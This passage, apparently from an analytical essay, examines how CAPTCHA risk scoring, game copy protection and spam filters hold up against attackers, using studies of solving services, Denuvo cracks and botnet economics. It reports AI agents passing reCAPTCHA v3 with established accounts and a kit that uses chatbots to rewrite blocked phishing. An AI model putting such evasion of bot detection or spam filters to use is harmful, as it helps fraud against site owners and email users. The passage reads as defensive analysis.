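The P in CAPTCHA stands for "public" because its inventors held that a test must not depend on a secret design. Risk scoring gives up that rule. Outsiders know roughly what kinds of signals Google uses but not how it weighs them. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that answer online surveys, used reCAPTCHA v3 as one of its checks. It could describe the scoring only in general terms, as based on behaviour and the visitor's history with suspicious sites.

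Risk scoring relies on keeping its signals secret, which is a weakness by the standards of cryptography because an attacker who works out the signals can imitate them. But the defender can change the signals without asking visitors to learn or install anything. CAPTCHA designers were running out of puzzles that people could solve and programs couldn't. A scoring service only needs some difference between abusive visitors and the rest, and it can combine many weak differences.

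The attacker also learns less from each attempt. With a puzzle, the attacker finds out immediately whether an answer was right. With v3, the score goes to the shop, so an attacker whose order fails can't tell whether the cause was the internet address, the typing or something that happened last month. The shop can delay the feedback further by accepting the order and cancelling it an hour later.

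Scoring also lets the defender link attempts. Liu recommended putting v3 on several pages of a site so that Google could look for patterns across a visit. Google can also compare visits to different sites. The earlier calculation of how long a defence survives repeated attempts assumed that every attempt had the same chance of success. If each suspicious attempt lowers the score of the next, each attempt is less likely to succeed than the one before. AI developers hope for the same effect when they review an account's history.

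### How well scoring has held up

Ousat and colleagues tested seven commercial CAPTCHA-solving services against defences on the researchers' own web pages, with 100 attempts for each pairing of service and defence. All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the checkbox, every time. The six that offered Turnstile solving also passed it every time. Against reCAPTCHA v3, the seven had an average success rate of 23%. Three never got a score above 0.5, and the best succeeded 63% of the time.

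So v3 did make the solving services, which had made harder puzzles pointless, somewhat less effective. Ousat and colleagues suggest that a token obtained elsewhere carries little of the history that v3 uses to set its score. Turnstile gained no such advantage, although it also works mostly in the background.

However, the gain is small in money terms. The services charged between 10 cents and $5 per 1,000 solutions. Even at $5 and one service's success rate of 26%, a pass costs about 2 cents. This matters to a ticket reseller only if failed attempts have consequences, such as a blocked card or a worse score next time.

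AI agents did better than the services once they had an established Google account. Ousat and colleagues ran four agents against v3. Without such an account, every agent scored 0.1, and a newly created account didn't help. With an established account, each succeeded on at least 18 of 20 attempts, and the few failures came from the agents' own mistakes in completing the login. In a larger test, every login that an agent completed scored at least 0.9, whichever language model the agent used, so v3 was in effect scoring the account's history rather than its current user.

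Ousat and colleagues conclude that v3 added no measurable cost to each attempt. But they already had the account, so their result leaves out its price. If an account costs A and lasts for n uses, it adds A/n to the cost of each use. A $20 account adds 2 cents per purchase if it lasts for 1,000 purchases, and $2 if it lasts for ten. The experiment can't show how long an account would last in real abuse, because the agents only logged in to test pages, where no shop lost money and no victim complained. Defenders have more influence over n than over A, and they have to notice abuse quickly to keep n small.

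Attackers invest in looking trustworthy. hCaptcha's *Why CAPTCHAs Will Be With Us Always* shows a wall of more than 10,000 phones that belonged to a Chinese bot operation. Ousat and colleagues cite an estimate that solving services earn between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year, a wide range that mainly reflects how little is known about the trade. They also cite a 2025 report on 22 groups that break into accounts with stolen passwords, in which 85% of the targeted organisations already had some form of bot detection.

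Scoring seems to stop a lot of ordinary automation but not a well-prepared attacker. Ousat and colleagues mention two earlier academic attacks on v3 that succeeded 97.4% and 99.6% of the time, the second after months of training. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) reports a research agent that passed nearly all the commercial defences in its test. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) found that a combination of defences blocked most automated tools, but a few agents passed them all. Some agents whose makers advertised them as hard to detect were easier to detect than other agents.

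### Missing error rates

A scoring system can err by admitting a bot or by flagging a person. The rate of one error means little without the rate of the other, because a system that flags everyone catches every bot. Google's announcements of 2013, 2014 and 2018 and Cloudflare's announcement of Turnstile give neither rate. *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) reports a 51% average reduction in account takeovers but not how many legitimate customers the system turned away.

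Some smaller vendors have run comparisons that their own products won. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* tested five systems on 150 automated sessions each. The systems caught between 33% and 87% of the sessions, and Roundtable's caught the most. The company acknowledges that it didn't measure how often the systems wrongly flagged people, and that it ran the bots on their default settings without trying to beat any particular system.

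Resemble AI, another vendor, later tested detection tools on disguised agents. Six rival tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of them, and Resemble's own tool caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company published neither the sample size nor the error rate for humans. The two vendors' results probably differ largely because they chose different bots, so neither test shows what detection rate a site owner could expect.

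DataDome, a bot-protection vendor, says that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge, according to AIMultiple, a commercial comparison site. AIMultiple's own test recorded a block rate of 16.0% for DataDome across 92 websites. A cautious system could produce both numbers, since it would rarely bother people but would let many bots through. To judge the system, a site owner would need both rates measured at the same setting by someone with no commercial interest in the result.

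### hCaptcha's case for keeping puzzles

hCaptcha offers a reason why error rates are so hard to find. Abusers try to look human, so a service that only scores visitors has no reliable way to learn which of its scores were wrong. An occasional puzzle provides a check, and without one, hCaptcha argues, accuracy tends to decline over time. It adds that customers who compared the two products found high rates of both kinds of error in Google's scoring, but it gives no figures. hCaptcha sells puzzles, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

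A risk-scoring system does need evidence of which visitors are abusive, but a puzzle can provide it only if the puzzle's results are reliable. In tests by Ousat and colleagues, two solving services passed hCaptcha's easy version every time. On the hard version, one passed 58% of the time and the other passed every time. A scoring system trained on those results would classify some abusers as legitimate. Site owners also have disputed card payments, spam reports and complaints about stolen accounts. This evidence concerns the harm itself, though it arrives late and misses abuse that nobody reports.

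By February 2026, the company was making the more modest claim that puzzles raise attackers' costs and slow their attacks (hCaptcha, 2026). This has some support, since only two of the seven solving services handled hCaptcha, and they typically took one to two minutes on the hard version. But they charged no more than $2.99 per 1,000 solves, which would put off only attackers with very thin margins. hCaptcha also writes that most visitors to sites using its paid products encounter no friction, so its business relies on scoring first and on puzzles as a backup, much as Google's does.

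### Tracking, dependence and exclusion

People now spend less time on puzzles but give up more information. HotHardware's *Cloudflare Releases Turnstile Challenge System As A Gridless CAPTCHA Alternative* describes a concern that Google may link what it learns through reCAPTCHA to people's Google accounts and favour those who are signed in. Tatoris and colleagues, who work for a competitor, raised a similar objection about Google's cookies but noted that Google denies using the data to target advertisements. In experiments by Ousat and colleagues, an established account raised an agent's score from 0.1 to at least 0.7, which supports the concern about favouring signed-in users.

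A history is more informative when it covers more websites, which favours large firms. In 2022 Cloudflare put reCAPTCHA's market share at 98%. In the survey by Ousat and colleagues, reCAPTCHA versions 2 and 3 accounted for 92% of the sites that used one of the four services, though counting other services would lower that share. When a firm of this size misjudges someone, that person may have trouble on thousands of sites, and the owners of those sites can't see why.

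Some people had trouble from the start. Commenters on Google's 2013 announcement complained that they got much harder puzzles when they used private browsing or a browser without Google cookies. One, who needed 10 to 15 tries for each puzzle and feared that every failure made them look more like a bot, had removed reCAPTCHA from their own website to spare visitors the same trouble. These are only anecdotes, but Google has published nothing that shows how common such cases were.

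By 2026 the requirements extended to visitors' devices. *Google wants you to prove you're human* (McNeal, 2026) reports that reCAPTCHA now requires a recent version of Google Play Services on Android phones. This is a serious problem for people who use GrapheneOS or another version of Android without Google's software, often for privacy. Google is also testing a check that asks visitors to make hand gestures in front of a webcam, with picture and audio puzzles for those who can't. *Keeping the Web Open and Private in the Bot Era* (Jackson, 2026), a post from Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, argues that increasingly aggressive measures against bots are damaging privacy and open access to the web.

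Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to a particular device, so that an attacker can't move a trusted account to another machine. This would make established accounts more expensive to trade, but it would also give the makers of phones and operating systems more say over who can use the web, and leave people with unusual devices fewer ways to show that they are harmless. hCaptcha objects that attackers have repeatedly broken the attestation schemes on popular consumer hardware, and that a lasting repair may require users to replace their devices.

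### Agents that act for someone

Scoring, like the puzzle, was designed on the assumption that most automated visitors were unwelcome. Rijo reports that by early June 2026, 57.4% of requests for web pages on Cloudflare's network were automated. According to *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web*, AI agents that carry out tasks for people were still a tiny part of AI-driven traffic in 2025, but their numbers were growing fast. Fortune (2026) notes that such counts include only traffic that identifies itself as automated or matches a known pattern, so they miss agents that browse like people.

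Someone might ask an AI assistant to buy two concert tickets, while a reseller asks the same assistant to buy two hundred. A test that perfectly distinguished humans from software would reject both, and the venue would lose a genuine customer. The venue needs to know who is responsible for each visitor, and whether that person has already bought tickets through ten other agents.

Signed identity is part of the answer. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, the company that runs an agent signs the agent's requests with a private key and publishes a matching public key, which websites use to check the signature. The method can be entirely public, as the inventors of the CAPTCHA wanted their tests to be, because only the private key has to stay secret. Google included support for Web Bot Auth in April 2026, when it made reCAPTCHA part of a larger product called Fraud Defense. Zhen writes that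 site owners can now admit or block agents by identity, type of automation and risk score, and that Google is working to connect agents with the people behind them. If an agent's behaviour looks fraudulent, the site can ask for a human to respond to a QR code.

A signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not the customer who gave the order. The venue must either rely on that company to act against resellers or stop admitting its agents. Operators of abusive bots have no reason to sign anything, so the venue still needs to score visitors who arrive without a signature.

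In June 2026 Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a scheme to vouch for people online without identifying them. According to TechSpot's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Edge, and Firefox to tackle bot traffic*, a website with good reason to believe a visitor is a person would issue anonymous tokens to their browser. The browser could then present a token to another site as evidence that a person, or an agent acting for one, was behind the visit. The second site would learn neither who the visitor was nor which site had issued the token.

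The partners plan to submit PACT for standardisation, and important details remain open, including what a site must know about someone before vouching for them. Anonymity also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If an agent with a valid token buys two hundred tickets, the venue can refuse the next order, but it can't tell whether the next token belongs to the same person. Unless the issuing sites limit how many tokens each person gets, a reseller could collect them from many people, much as attackers already collect phones and accounts.

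## Copy protection for music and games

A website can check visitors each time they return, so a bot that gets in today may be blocked tomorrow. A company that sells a song or a game as a file can't check again after the sale, because the customer already has the whole product. Copy protection, also called digital rights management (DRM), is meant to control what the customer does with that file.

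### Giving the customer both lock and key

Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders, and the sender trusts the recipient. With copy protection, the customer is also the suspected attacker. A shop sells an encrypted song with a licence that might allow playback on three computers. The player software checks the licence, unlocks the song with a key and sends the sound to the speakers. The seller can try to hide the key but has to supply it, so both the key and the unlocked song must exist, at least briefly, on a machine that the customer owns and can examine at leisure.

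Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), argued that no such system could keep popular works from spreading. All four worked at Microsoft. By "darknet" they meant every means of sharing copies, from discs passed between friends to file-sharing networks. Their argument has three premises:

1. Some fraction of users will have any widely distributed work in a form that they can copy.
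2. Users will copy works if they can and if the works interest them.
3. Fast connections link users to one another.

If all three hold, a single unprotected copy can reach everyone who wants the work. The first premise is the boldest, but one capable customer is enough to make it true. Small chances add up across customers just as they do across repeated attempts on one defence. If each customer independently has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the protection and sharing the result, a game that sells a million copies has about a 37% chance of staying protected, and a game that sells ten million has less than one chance in 20,000. The premise can also hold without anyone breaking the protection, for instance if someone leaks a film before the studio has protected it. It doesn't cover cases such as a secret report with twenty known readers, which Biddle and colleagues excluded.

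The second premise doesn't specify how many people will prefer a free copy to a purchase. In 2002, films took so long to download that only determined users did so instead of renting them for a few dollars. Companies mostly tried to obey the law, so sellers with business customers had less to fear from copying. The argument therefore shows that copies will leak, but not how much money the seller will lose.

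The third premise determines how much a leak matters. If copies reached everyone instantly, even sophisticated protection would be useless. Weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because someone in each group would have to break it again. Sellers can therefore try to slow the spread of copies as well as prevent the first one. Courts slowed the spread by shutting down Napster, a file-sharing service whose users stored the music but relied on a central index to find it. Later networks had no central index to shut down.

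Biddle and colleagues also called a protection system weak if someone who defeated one customer's player could use that knowledge to defeat all the others ("break once, break everywhere"). The encryption on DVDs was weak in this sense, and the code that defeated it spread on websites and even T-shirts, although US law prohibited such tools. A seller can update a broken system to protect future releases, but it can't recall copies already in circulation, and neither can the developer of an open-weight model.

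They were less dismissive of fingerprinting, in which the seller marks each copy with the buyer's identity, lets the buyer use it freely and traces any copy that turns up on a sharing network. This approach tries to make sharing riskier and gives up on preventing the first copy. But they expected individually marked copies to be expensive to distribute, and doubted that a statistical match would easily prove a crime.

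"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" argues that stronger protection can drive away buyers, because a locked song does less for its owner than a free, unlocked copy. It advises sellers who compete with free copies to offer convenience and low prices, and says they would probably earn more without protection.

### The end of locked downloads

The big record labels did not take this advice at first. Their American trade body reported that music sales fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to $7.7 billion in 2009, and it blamed piracy. The labels insisted on copy protection when they began to sell downloads through shops such as Apple's iTunes.

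In 2005 the record company Sony BMG caused a scandal with copy-protected CDs. On buyers' Windows computers, the discs installed software that hid itself from the owner, and malicious programs could use it to hide too. Sony BMG recalled the discs and settled lawsuits. The software harmed only people who put a legitimate disc in their computer, while those who downloaded pirated copies of the same albums avoided it.

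Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, asked the labels to give up copy protection in an open letter of February 2007, *Thoughts on Music*. He pointed out that in 2006 online shops sold fewer than 2 billion protected songs, while the labels sold more than 20 billion songs without protection on CDs. Anyone who wanted an unprotected copy could usually make one from a disc, so protecting downloads did very little to stop songs from spreading. Jobs also had his own reason for writing, since European consumer authorities were pressing Apple to make music from its shop playable on other companies' devices.

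Two months later EMI became the first of the four major labels to drop protection from its whole catalogue. For *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*, Zhang (2014) interviewed Barney Wragg, who had been responsible for the decision. Wragg said that protection made music cumbersome to use and had never stopped flagrant piracy. Many people took the announcement for an April Fool's joke, and he recalled that the other labels stopped inviting him to industry meetings. By April 2009 the other three labels had also dropped protection from their whole catalogues, after Apple, which controlled more than 80% of online music sales, negotiated deals with them.

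### What happened to sales

For two years, then, EMI sold unprotected music while its three rivals still sold most of theirs locked. Zhang used this gap to estimate what protection had done to sales. The study covers 5,864 albums by 634 artists, all released before 2007, with monthly American sales for each. It compares the change at EMI with the change at the other labels:

effect = (EMI after − EMI before) − (others after − others before)

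Economists call this a difference-in-differences design. Anything that affected all labels equally, such as the growth of iTunes, cancels out.

EMI's digital sales rose by about 10% relative to the others. The estimate varied between 8% and 13%, depending on which albums and controls Zhang included. EMI's sales had shown no clear upward trend before the change. The gain came from obscure albums. Sales rose 30% for albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years, but did not change significantly for those that had sold more than a million. The result for these bestsellers is compatible with anything from a loss of about 32% to a gain of about 23%.

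Zhang attributes the gain to people discovering new artists by sharing songs with friends. To test this, Zhang looked at EMI artists who had also released albums with other labels. Sales of their obscure albums on those labels rose too, even though EMI's decision had not unlocked them. This is hard to explain if buyers simply valued unlocked files more.

The overall figure is less certain than the comparison between obscure and popular albums. Only EMI dropped protection in 2007, so any other change it made that spring would look like an effect of the decision. But the other labels sold some unprotected music through Amazon from that autumn, which may have made the measured effect too small. The study doesn't measure piracy, which may also have increased. Labels care more about revenue, though, and by Zhang's rough calculation EMI earned over $8 million more from the albums in the sample.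 That supports the prediction of Biddle and colleagues that sellers would earn more without protection, though not for hits, and partly for a reason they hadn't given.

### Streaming

Streaming services such as Spotify then changed what the labels sold. A subscriber pays for continuing access to nearly all recorded music, on any device, with search and recommendations. Pirated files are free, but the listener has to find, store and organise them, and search again for each new release. Streaming competes with piracy on convenience and price, and it now brings in most of the labels' revenue.

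The record labels dropped copy protection for downloads but kept it in a smaller role for streaming. Streaming services still encrypt songs, mainly so that subscribers can't keep their saved songs after cancelling. If someone breaks the encryption and copies a song, the service loses little, since unprotected copies of most songs already circulate. The main barrier is now the account, which the service can check at each use and close if the subscriber stops paying.

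### Games and the first twelve weeks

Game publishers kept paying for protection, even though they expected crackers to defeat it. The best-known product is Denuvo, which adds checks that make a PC game harder to alter and copy. Many players dislike it and blame it for making games run badly. Publishers including Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix use it around a game's launch and remove it months later, according to TechSpot.

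William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, estimated what the delay is worth. According to heise's *Games*, the study covered 86 games with Denuvo released on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Crackers defeated some games within days and others only after months. A simple comparison of revenues would mislead if they had reached the most popular games first, but Volckmann found that a game's price, user ratings and genre did not predict how quickly it was cracked, provided that cracking groups were interested in it at all. The timing was therefore close to random, so he could compare a game that lost its protection early with similar games that still had theirs.

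An early crack reduced a game's total revenue by about 20%. If the protection lasted at least twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero, because most people willing to pay full price had already bought the game. Press reports differ on what a further figure, 15%, measures. TechSpot describes it as the share of total revenue that Denuvo protected on average, while heise describes it as the average loss of cracked games over the first twelve weeks.

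A publisher can use these results to decide whether protection is worth its price. Let R be the revenue the game would earn without piracy, F the cost of the protection and s the probability that it lasts twelve weeks. If it otherwise fails on the first day, protection pays when

0.2 × R × s > F

For a game that would earn $10 million, protection that costs $200,000 breaks even if it succeeds one time in ten. Partial successes help too, since a crack in the sixth week does less damage than one on the first day.

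This calculation leaves out customers who refuse to buy a game with Denuvo. Volckmann couldn't count them because every game in the study launched with it. Their lost purchases are another reason to remove protection once it has served its purpose, which Volckmann recommends doing after three months. Notebookcheck's *Decoding Denuvo's impact* further concludes that publishers should prefer short contracts.

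The same reasoning explains why the labels had less to gain from a delay. Zhang's sample includes albums from as far back as 1975 that still sold decades later, so a twelve-week delay would have covered only a small part of the time an album earns money. The labels also sold the same songs unlocked on CD, so pirates could copy them without waiting, whereas a publisher that releases a game only in protected form can make pirates wait.

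### When the delay disappears

By 2026 Denuvo was protecting games for much less time. GamingOnLinux's *Denuvo DRM reportedly fully cracked open* (2026) relays a claim from a Reddit thread that by 26 April players could get around the protection on every game that relied on Denuvo alone, except virtual-reality games. Some of these workarounds were less attractive than a normal crack because they required players to weaken their computers' security.

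In September, crackers released six more games in about 24 hours. According to Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours*, none of the six had come out in 2026, so by Volckmann's figures their publishers probably lost little. Cracks of new releases matter more. *Pragmata* went uncracked for about a month, which is only a third of the twelve weeks, though probably the most valuable third. *LEGO Batman: Legacy of the Dark Knight* was cracked almost as soon as it went on sale. Tom's Hardware's *Cracked version of Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced leaked* describes a protected game that pirates could play days before its release, in which case the protection didn't delay piracy past the release date.

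Volckmann's data end in 2022, so they can't show how long protection lasts now. The estimate of what twelve weeks are worth may still be roughly right, but s has fallen. If s drops to 1%, the publisher in the example would spend $200,000 to save an expected $20,000. A publisher can track s by recording how many days the protection on each new game lasts, and stop paying for protection when the expected saving no longer covers the fee.

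Some publishers have already changed their approach. TechSpot's *007 First Light drops Denuvo from Steam version* (2026) reports that the game's publisher removed Denuvo from the Steam version two months after launch. GamingOnLinux reports that another publisher, 2K, apparently responded to the cracks by making games check in online. Such checks move the defence from the customer's computer towards the publisher's servers. They work best for games that need a server anyway, because a pirated copy may lose its online features. In a single-player game, the check is one more piece of software on the customer's machine, and players who paid for the game resent it.

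Denuvo has also tried to make cracking riskier. In September 2026 it sued an anonymous cracker in a federal court in California over at least 26 games, as VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reports. The company asked for damages and an order against cracking future games. The complaint listed the cracker's Discord, Reddit and Steam accounts but no name. Sobiraj (2026), in *Denuvo versus voices38*, reports that by late November Denuvo's requests for information had failed to identify the cracker, and that it planned to try cryptocurrency services and internet providers next.

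## Email spam, a contest defenders kept up

Mail providers have kept filtering messages by content through more than twenty years of spammers adapting to their filters, and have added other defences around the content filter. They have kept it partly because a spam message that gets past a filter reaches one inbox, and the spammer has to get the next message past a filter too, whereas once someone cracks a game, everyone who wants a free copy can have one.

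### A filter that learns from words

Early filters looked for features that a programmer had noticed, such as a subject line in capitals. *A Plan for Spam* (Graham, 2002) described six months of writing such rules. A rule that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7% of Graham's spam but flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few per cent of spam were very hard to catch, and stricter rules flagged more legitimate messages.

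Graham then let a program find the evidence. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and about 4,000 legitimate ones. For collections of equal size, a word that occurs b times in spam and g times in legitimate mail has a spam probability of roughly

p = b / (b + 2g)

The 2 is there to protect legitimate mail. Suppose a new message contains three informative words:

| Word | Times in spam | Times in legitimate mail | Spam probability |
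| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mortgage | 400 | 10 | 95% |
| tonight | 20 | 100 | 9% |
| approved | 100 | 5 | 91% |

The filter combines them with Bayes' rule, a formula for weighing evidence:

P = p₁p₂p₃ / (p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃))

"Mortgage" and "tonight" alone give a combined spam probability of 67%, and adding "approved" raises it to 95%. Graham's filter used the fifteen words whose probabilities were furthest from 50%, and treated a message as spam if the combined probability exceeded 90%.

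That threshold fits his view that losing a legitimate message was about ten times as bad as receiving a spam. With C = 10 and L = 1, the rule for a web shop, which blocks a visitor when the chance of abuse exceeds C / (L + C), gives a threshold of 10/11, or 91%.

The filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 and flagged no legitimate mail. But Graham tested it on his own mail, which had an unusual vocabulary. He received many messages about Lisp, a programming language, and no spam that mentioned it, so the word was strong evidence that a message was legitimate. A filter shared by millions of people can't rely on such words. Graham wanted each user to have a personal filter, partly because that would make it harder for spammers to tune a message to get past every filter.

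### How spammers adapted

MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) recounts that spammers had already responded to simple word lists with spellings such as "V1agra" and "FREEE". A Bayesian filter learns a new spelling from the next batch of spam, and the disguise then counts against the message more heavily than the original word, because hardly anyone else writes it. Graham's first filter gave a message containing any form of "free" a 76% probability of being spam, based on that word alone. His *Better Bayesian Filtering* describes a version that scored the forms separately, with "free" at 65% in the body of a message and 98% in the subject line.

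Spammers moved on to software that made every message different. When providers began to block the addresses of known spam servers, spammers sent their mail through botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) describe this history in *Spamalytics*, and thought the contest had changed how spammers worked without much changing the size of the problem. By then, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day. More recently, Antipov (2026), in *ИИ-фильтр почты обвели вокруг пальца тем же трюком, что и в нулевых*, reports that a trick from the 2000s worked on an AI mail filter.

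Still, disguising a sales pitch to get past a filter usually makes it less persuasive, whereas a cracked game plays like the original. Graham expected filters to reduce spam to bland notes with a link, which few people would find tempting.

### Judging the sender as well as the message

Mail providers also track the reputations of the numerical internet address each message comes from and the domain it names, such as example.com. Kanich and colleagues checked a botnet they studied against a public blacklist of spamming addresses. Of 40,864 hijacked computers that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were listed before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam. The rest took a median of 1.5 hours to appear.

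A domain's reputation means little if anyone can forge its name. Google's *Email sender guidelines* describe three standards that deal with this:

- **SPF** lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- **DKIM** adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiving server uses to check that the domain's owner sent the message.
- **DMARC** requires the domain that passed one of those checks to match the one in the visible "From" line. It also lets the owner tell receiving servers what to do with mail that fails.

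Mail that forges a bank's address should fail these checks, but a criminal can register a new domain, set up all three standards for it, and send mail that passes. Authentication gives the provider a domain name it can attach complaints to, but it doesn't show that a message is honest.

Volume limits keep a new domain from doing much damage before complaints arrive. Gmail tracks how much mail each domain and IP address sends, and it advises senders to start with a low volume and increase it slowly. If a sender with little history suddenly doubles its volume, Gmail may delay its mail or lower its reputation.

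Recipients complain by marking messages as spam. If they often do this to mail from one domain, Gmail is more likely to send that domain's future mail to the spam folder. Senders who share an internet address also share its reputation, so an honest business's reputation can be damaged by another sender's spam.

### The 2024 rules and later enforcement

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo turned much of this advice into requirements for bulk senders. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. A domain that does so once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. Yahoo sets no fixed number. Mailgun, an email delivery company, quoted a Yahoo manager as saying that any organisation regularly sending mass mail should consider itself a bulk sender.

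Google requires these senders to use SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and to let people leave a marketing list with one click. They should keep the share of their inbox mail that users report as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%, which is 15 complaints per 5,000 messages.

Google tightened enforcement in stages. According to HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Google began by returning temporary errors for a small share of non-compliant mail and planned to start rejecting some of it in April 2024. From June 2024, senders with spam rates above 0.3% could not get Google's help with delivery problems until they had stayed below that rate for seven days in a row. In November 2025, Google began increasing both temporary and permanent rejections.

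An earlier requirement for some form of authentication had already cut the unauthenticated messages that Gmail users received by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*. Citing Google's figures, *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, by Valimail, which sells authentication services, reports that these messages fell by a further 65% after the new rules, or 265 billion fewer in 2024. These figures don't measure how much spam the rules stopped, because some spammers will have authenticated their domains and carried on.

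### What a 99.9% block rate leaves out

Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages every minute, or about 14 billion a day. If the rate were exactly 99.9%, about 14 million a day would get through, or roughly one every six months for each of Gmail's 2.5 billion users. Google doesn't explain how it counts the spam it misses, and it can hardly count spam that neither its systems nor its users recognise.

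Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, repeats the 99.9% figure and adds that a new language model blocks 20% more spam than before. These two company figures are hard to reconcile. If both described the same mail, Gmail would previously have missed at least a sixth of all spam, so they probably count different things.

The more serious gap is the rate of false positives, the legitimate messages that a filter treats as spam. Google acknowledges that they occur but gives no rate. Graham noticed that false positives become a worse problem as filters improve, because people stop checking a spam folder that almost never contains anything they want. Occasionally the errors are obvious, as when Gmail's filter failed on 24 January 2026. TechRepublic's *Gmail Spam Filter Breakdown Affects 1.8B Users* (2026) describes promotions flooding inboxes and false warnings on legitimate mail.

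Kanich and colleagues made an outside measurement, though an old one, by adding test accounts to a botnet's mailing lists and checking where its pharmacy advertisements ended up. About 7 in 100,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, 2 in 100,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' university, on a slightly lenient setting, let through 131 in 100,000. These figures come from a single campaign, and the researchers warned against using them to rank the services.

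### One sale per 12 million messages

Kanich and colleagues infiltrated the Storm botnet to find out what spam earned. They changed the links in some of the spam it was already sending, so that recipients who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised pharmacy. The copy recorded attempts to buy but took no payment details. Over 26 days, the botnet tried to deliver 347.6 million of these messages. Mail servers accepted about 24% of them, 10,522 people visited the site, and 28 tried to place orders, which totaled $2,731.88.

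That is about $8 per million messages. Spammers for hire reportedly charged just under $80 per million, so hiring them for the whole campaign would have cost more than $25,000. The pharmacy would probably also have kept about half the revenue. Kanich and colleagues concluded that hired delivery would have to be 20 times cheaper to make sense. Since the campaign continued, they suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves and paying only for the upkeep of their own network. They estimated that the whole network took in about $7,000 a day.

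A spammer's profit per message is

d × r × v − c

where d is the share of messages that reach an inbox, r the chance that one of those leads to a sale, v the spammer's earnings per sale and c the cost of sending a message. Suppose a spammer earns $4 per million messages and spends $2. If filters that used to let through 2% of the spam now let through 1%, earnings fall to $2 and the profit is gone. Sending more messages no longer helps, because none of them makes money. The filters still leak, but they have ruined the business.

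The other layers raise c. If a domain costs $10 and sends 100,000 messages before its reputation collapses, the spammer pays $100 per million messages for domains alone, more than ten times what Storm's advertisements earned per million. The Storm figures come from one campaign in 2008, and Kanich and colleagues cautioned against applying their conversion rates elsewhere. But any business with such thin margins is vulnerable to small increases in cost.

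### AI-written spam and phishing

By 2025 AI was writing about half of all spam, according to research covered in TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. Wei Hao, the study's lead author, said attackers mainly used AI to get past filters and correct their errors. Hao's advisor saw no reason for concern as long as AI-generated spam remained text. However, the researchers studied messages that a security company had already detected, so they couldn't measure how many others got through.

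Laboratory results are less reassuring. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an experiment in which several filters, including Gmail's, became substantially less accurate after a language model reworded phishing messages, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) found that AI-written phishing resembled legitimate mail more closely than older phishing did. Language models weaken the constraint Graham was counting on, because they can reword a pitch without making it clumsy. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a $6,000 kit that criminals can buy to do this rewriting.

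Defenders have used language models too. Google's new model reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day than its earlier systems did. Wen writes that Gmail users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier, despite a surge in email traffic. People only report scams they notice, so better-written scams could reduce the number of reports even if the filter hadn't improved.

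Microsoft (2026) detected 7.6 billion phishing emails between April and June 2026, down from 8.3 billion in the first quarter (TechRepublic, *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise*, 2026). The drop could mean that attackers sent fewer emails or that filters missed more of them. Filters for bulk mail probably still work, since billions of users would likely notice a large failure, but no provider publishes the share of AI-written phishing that it misses.

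### Why a leaky filter was good enough

Mail providers get fresh examples quickly and with little effort, because most people recognise ordinary spam at a glance and can report a message the filter missed with one click, which adds it to the training data. A web shop that scores its visitors may wait weeks for a disputed payment to reveal a mistake. Retraining a spam filter also requires no extra work from users, whereas each harder CAPTCHA took more of their time.

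Spam that gets past a filter usually does little harm, because the recipient deletes it. Providers can therefore set their filters leniently enough to protect legitimate mail and accept that some spam will arrive. If they had not been able to let some spam through, they would have had to block far more legitimate messages, and people might well have stopped trusting email.

Spammers also need volume, which makes them easy to track. Someone who has to send 12 million messages to make one sale leaves a trail of addresses, domains and complaints, and each new identity takes money or time. The content filter doesn't have to recognise every message if the provider can stop the sender after the first few thousand.

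### When one message is enough

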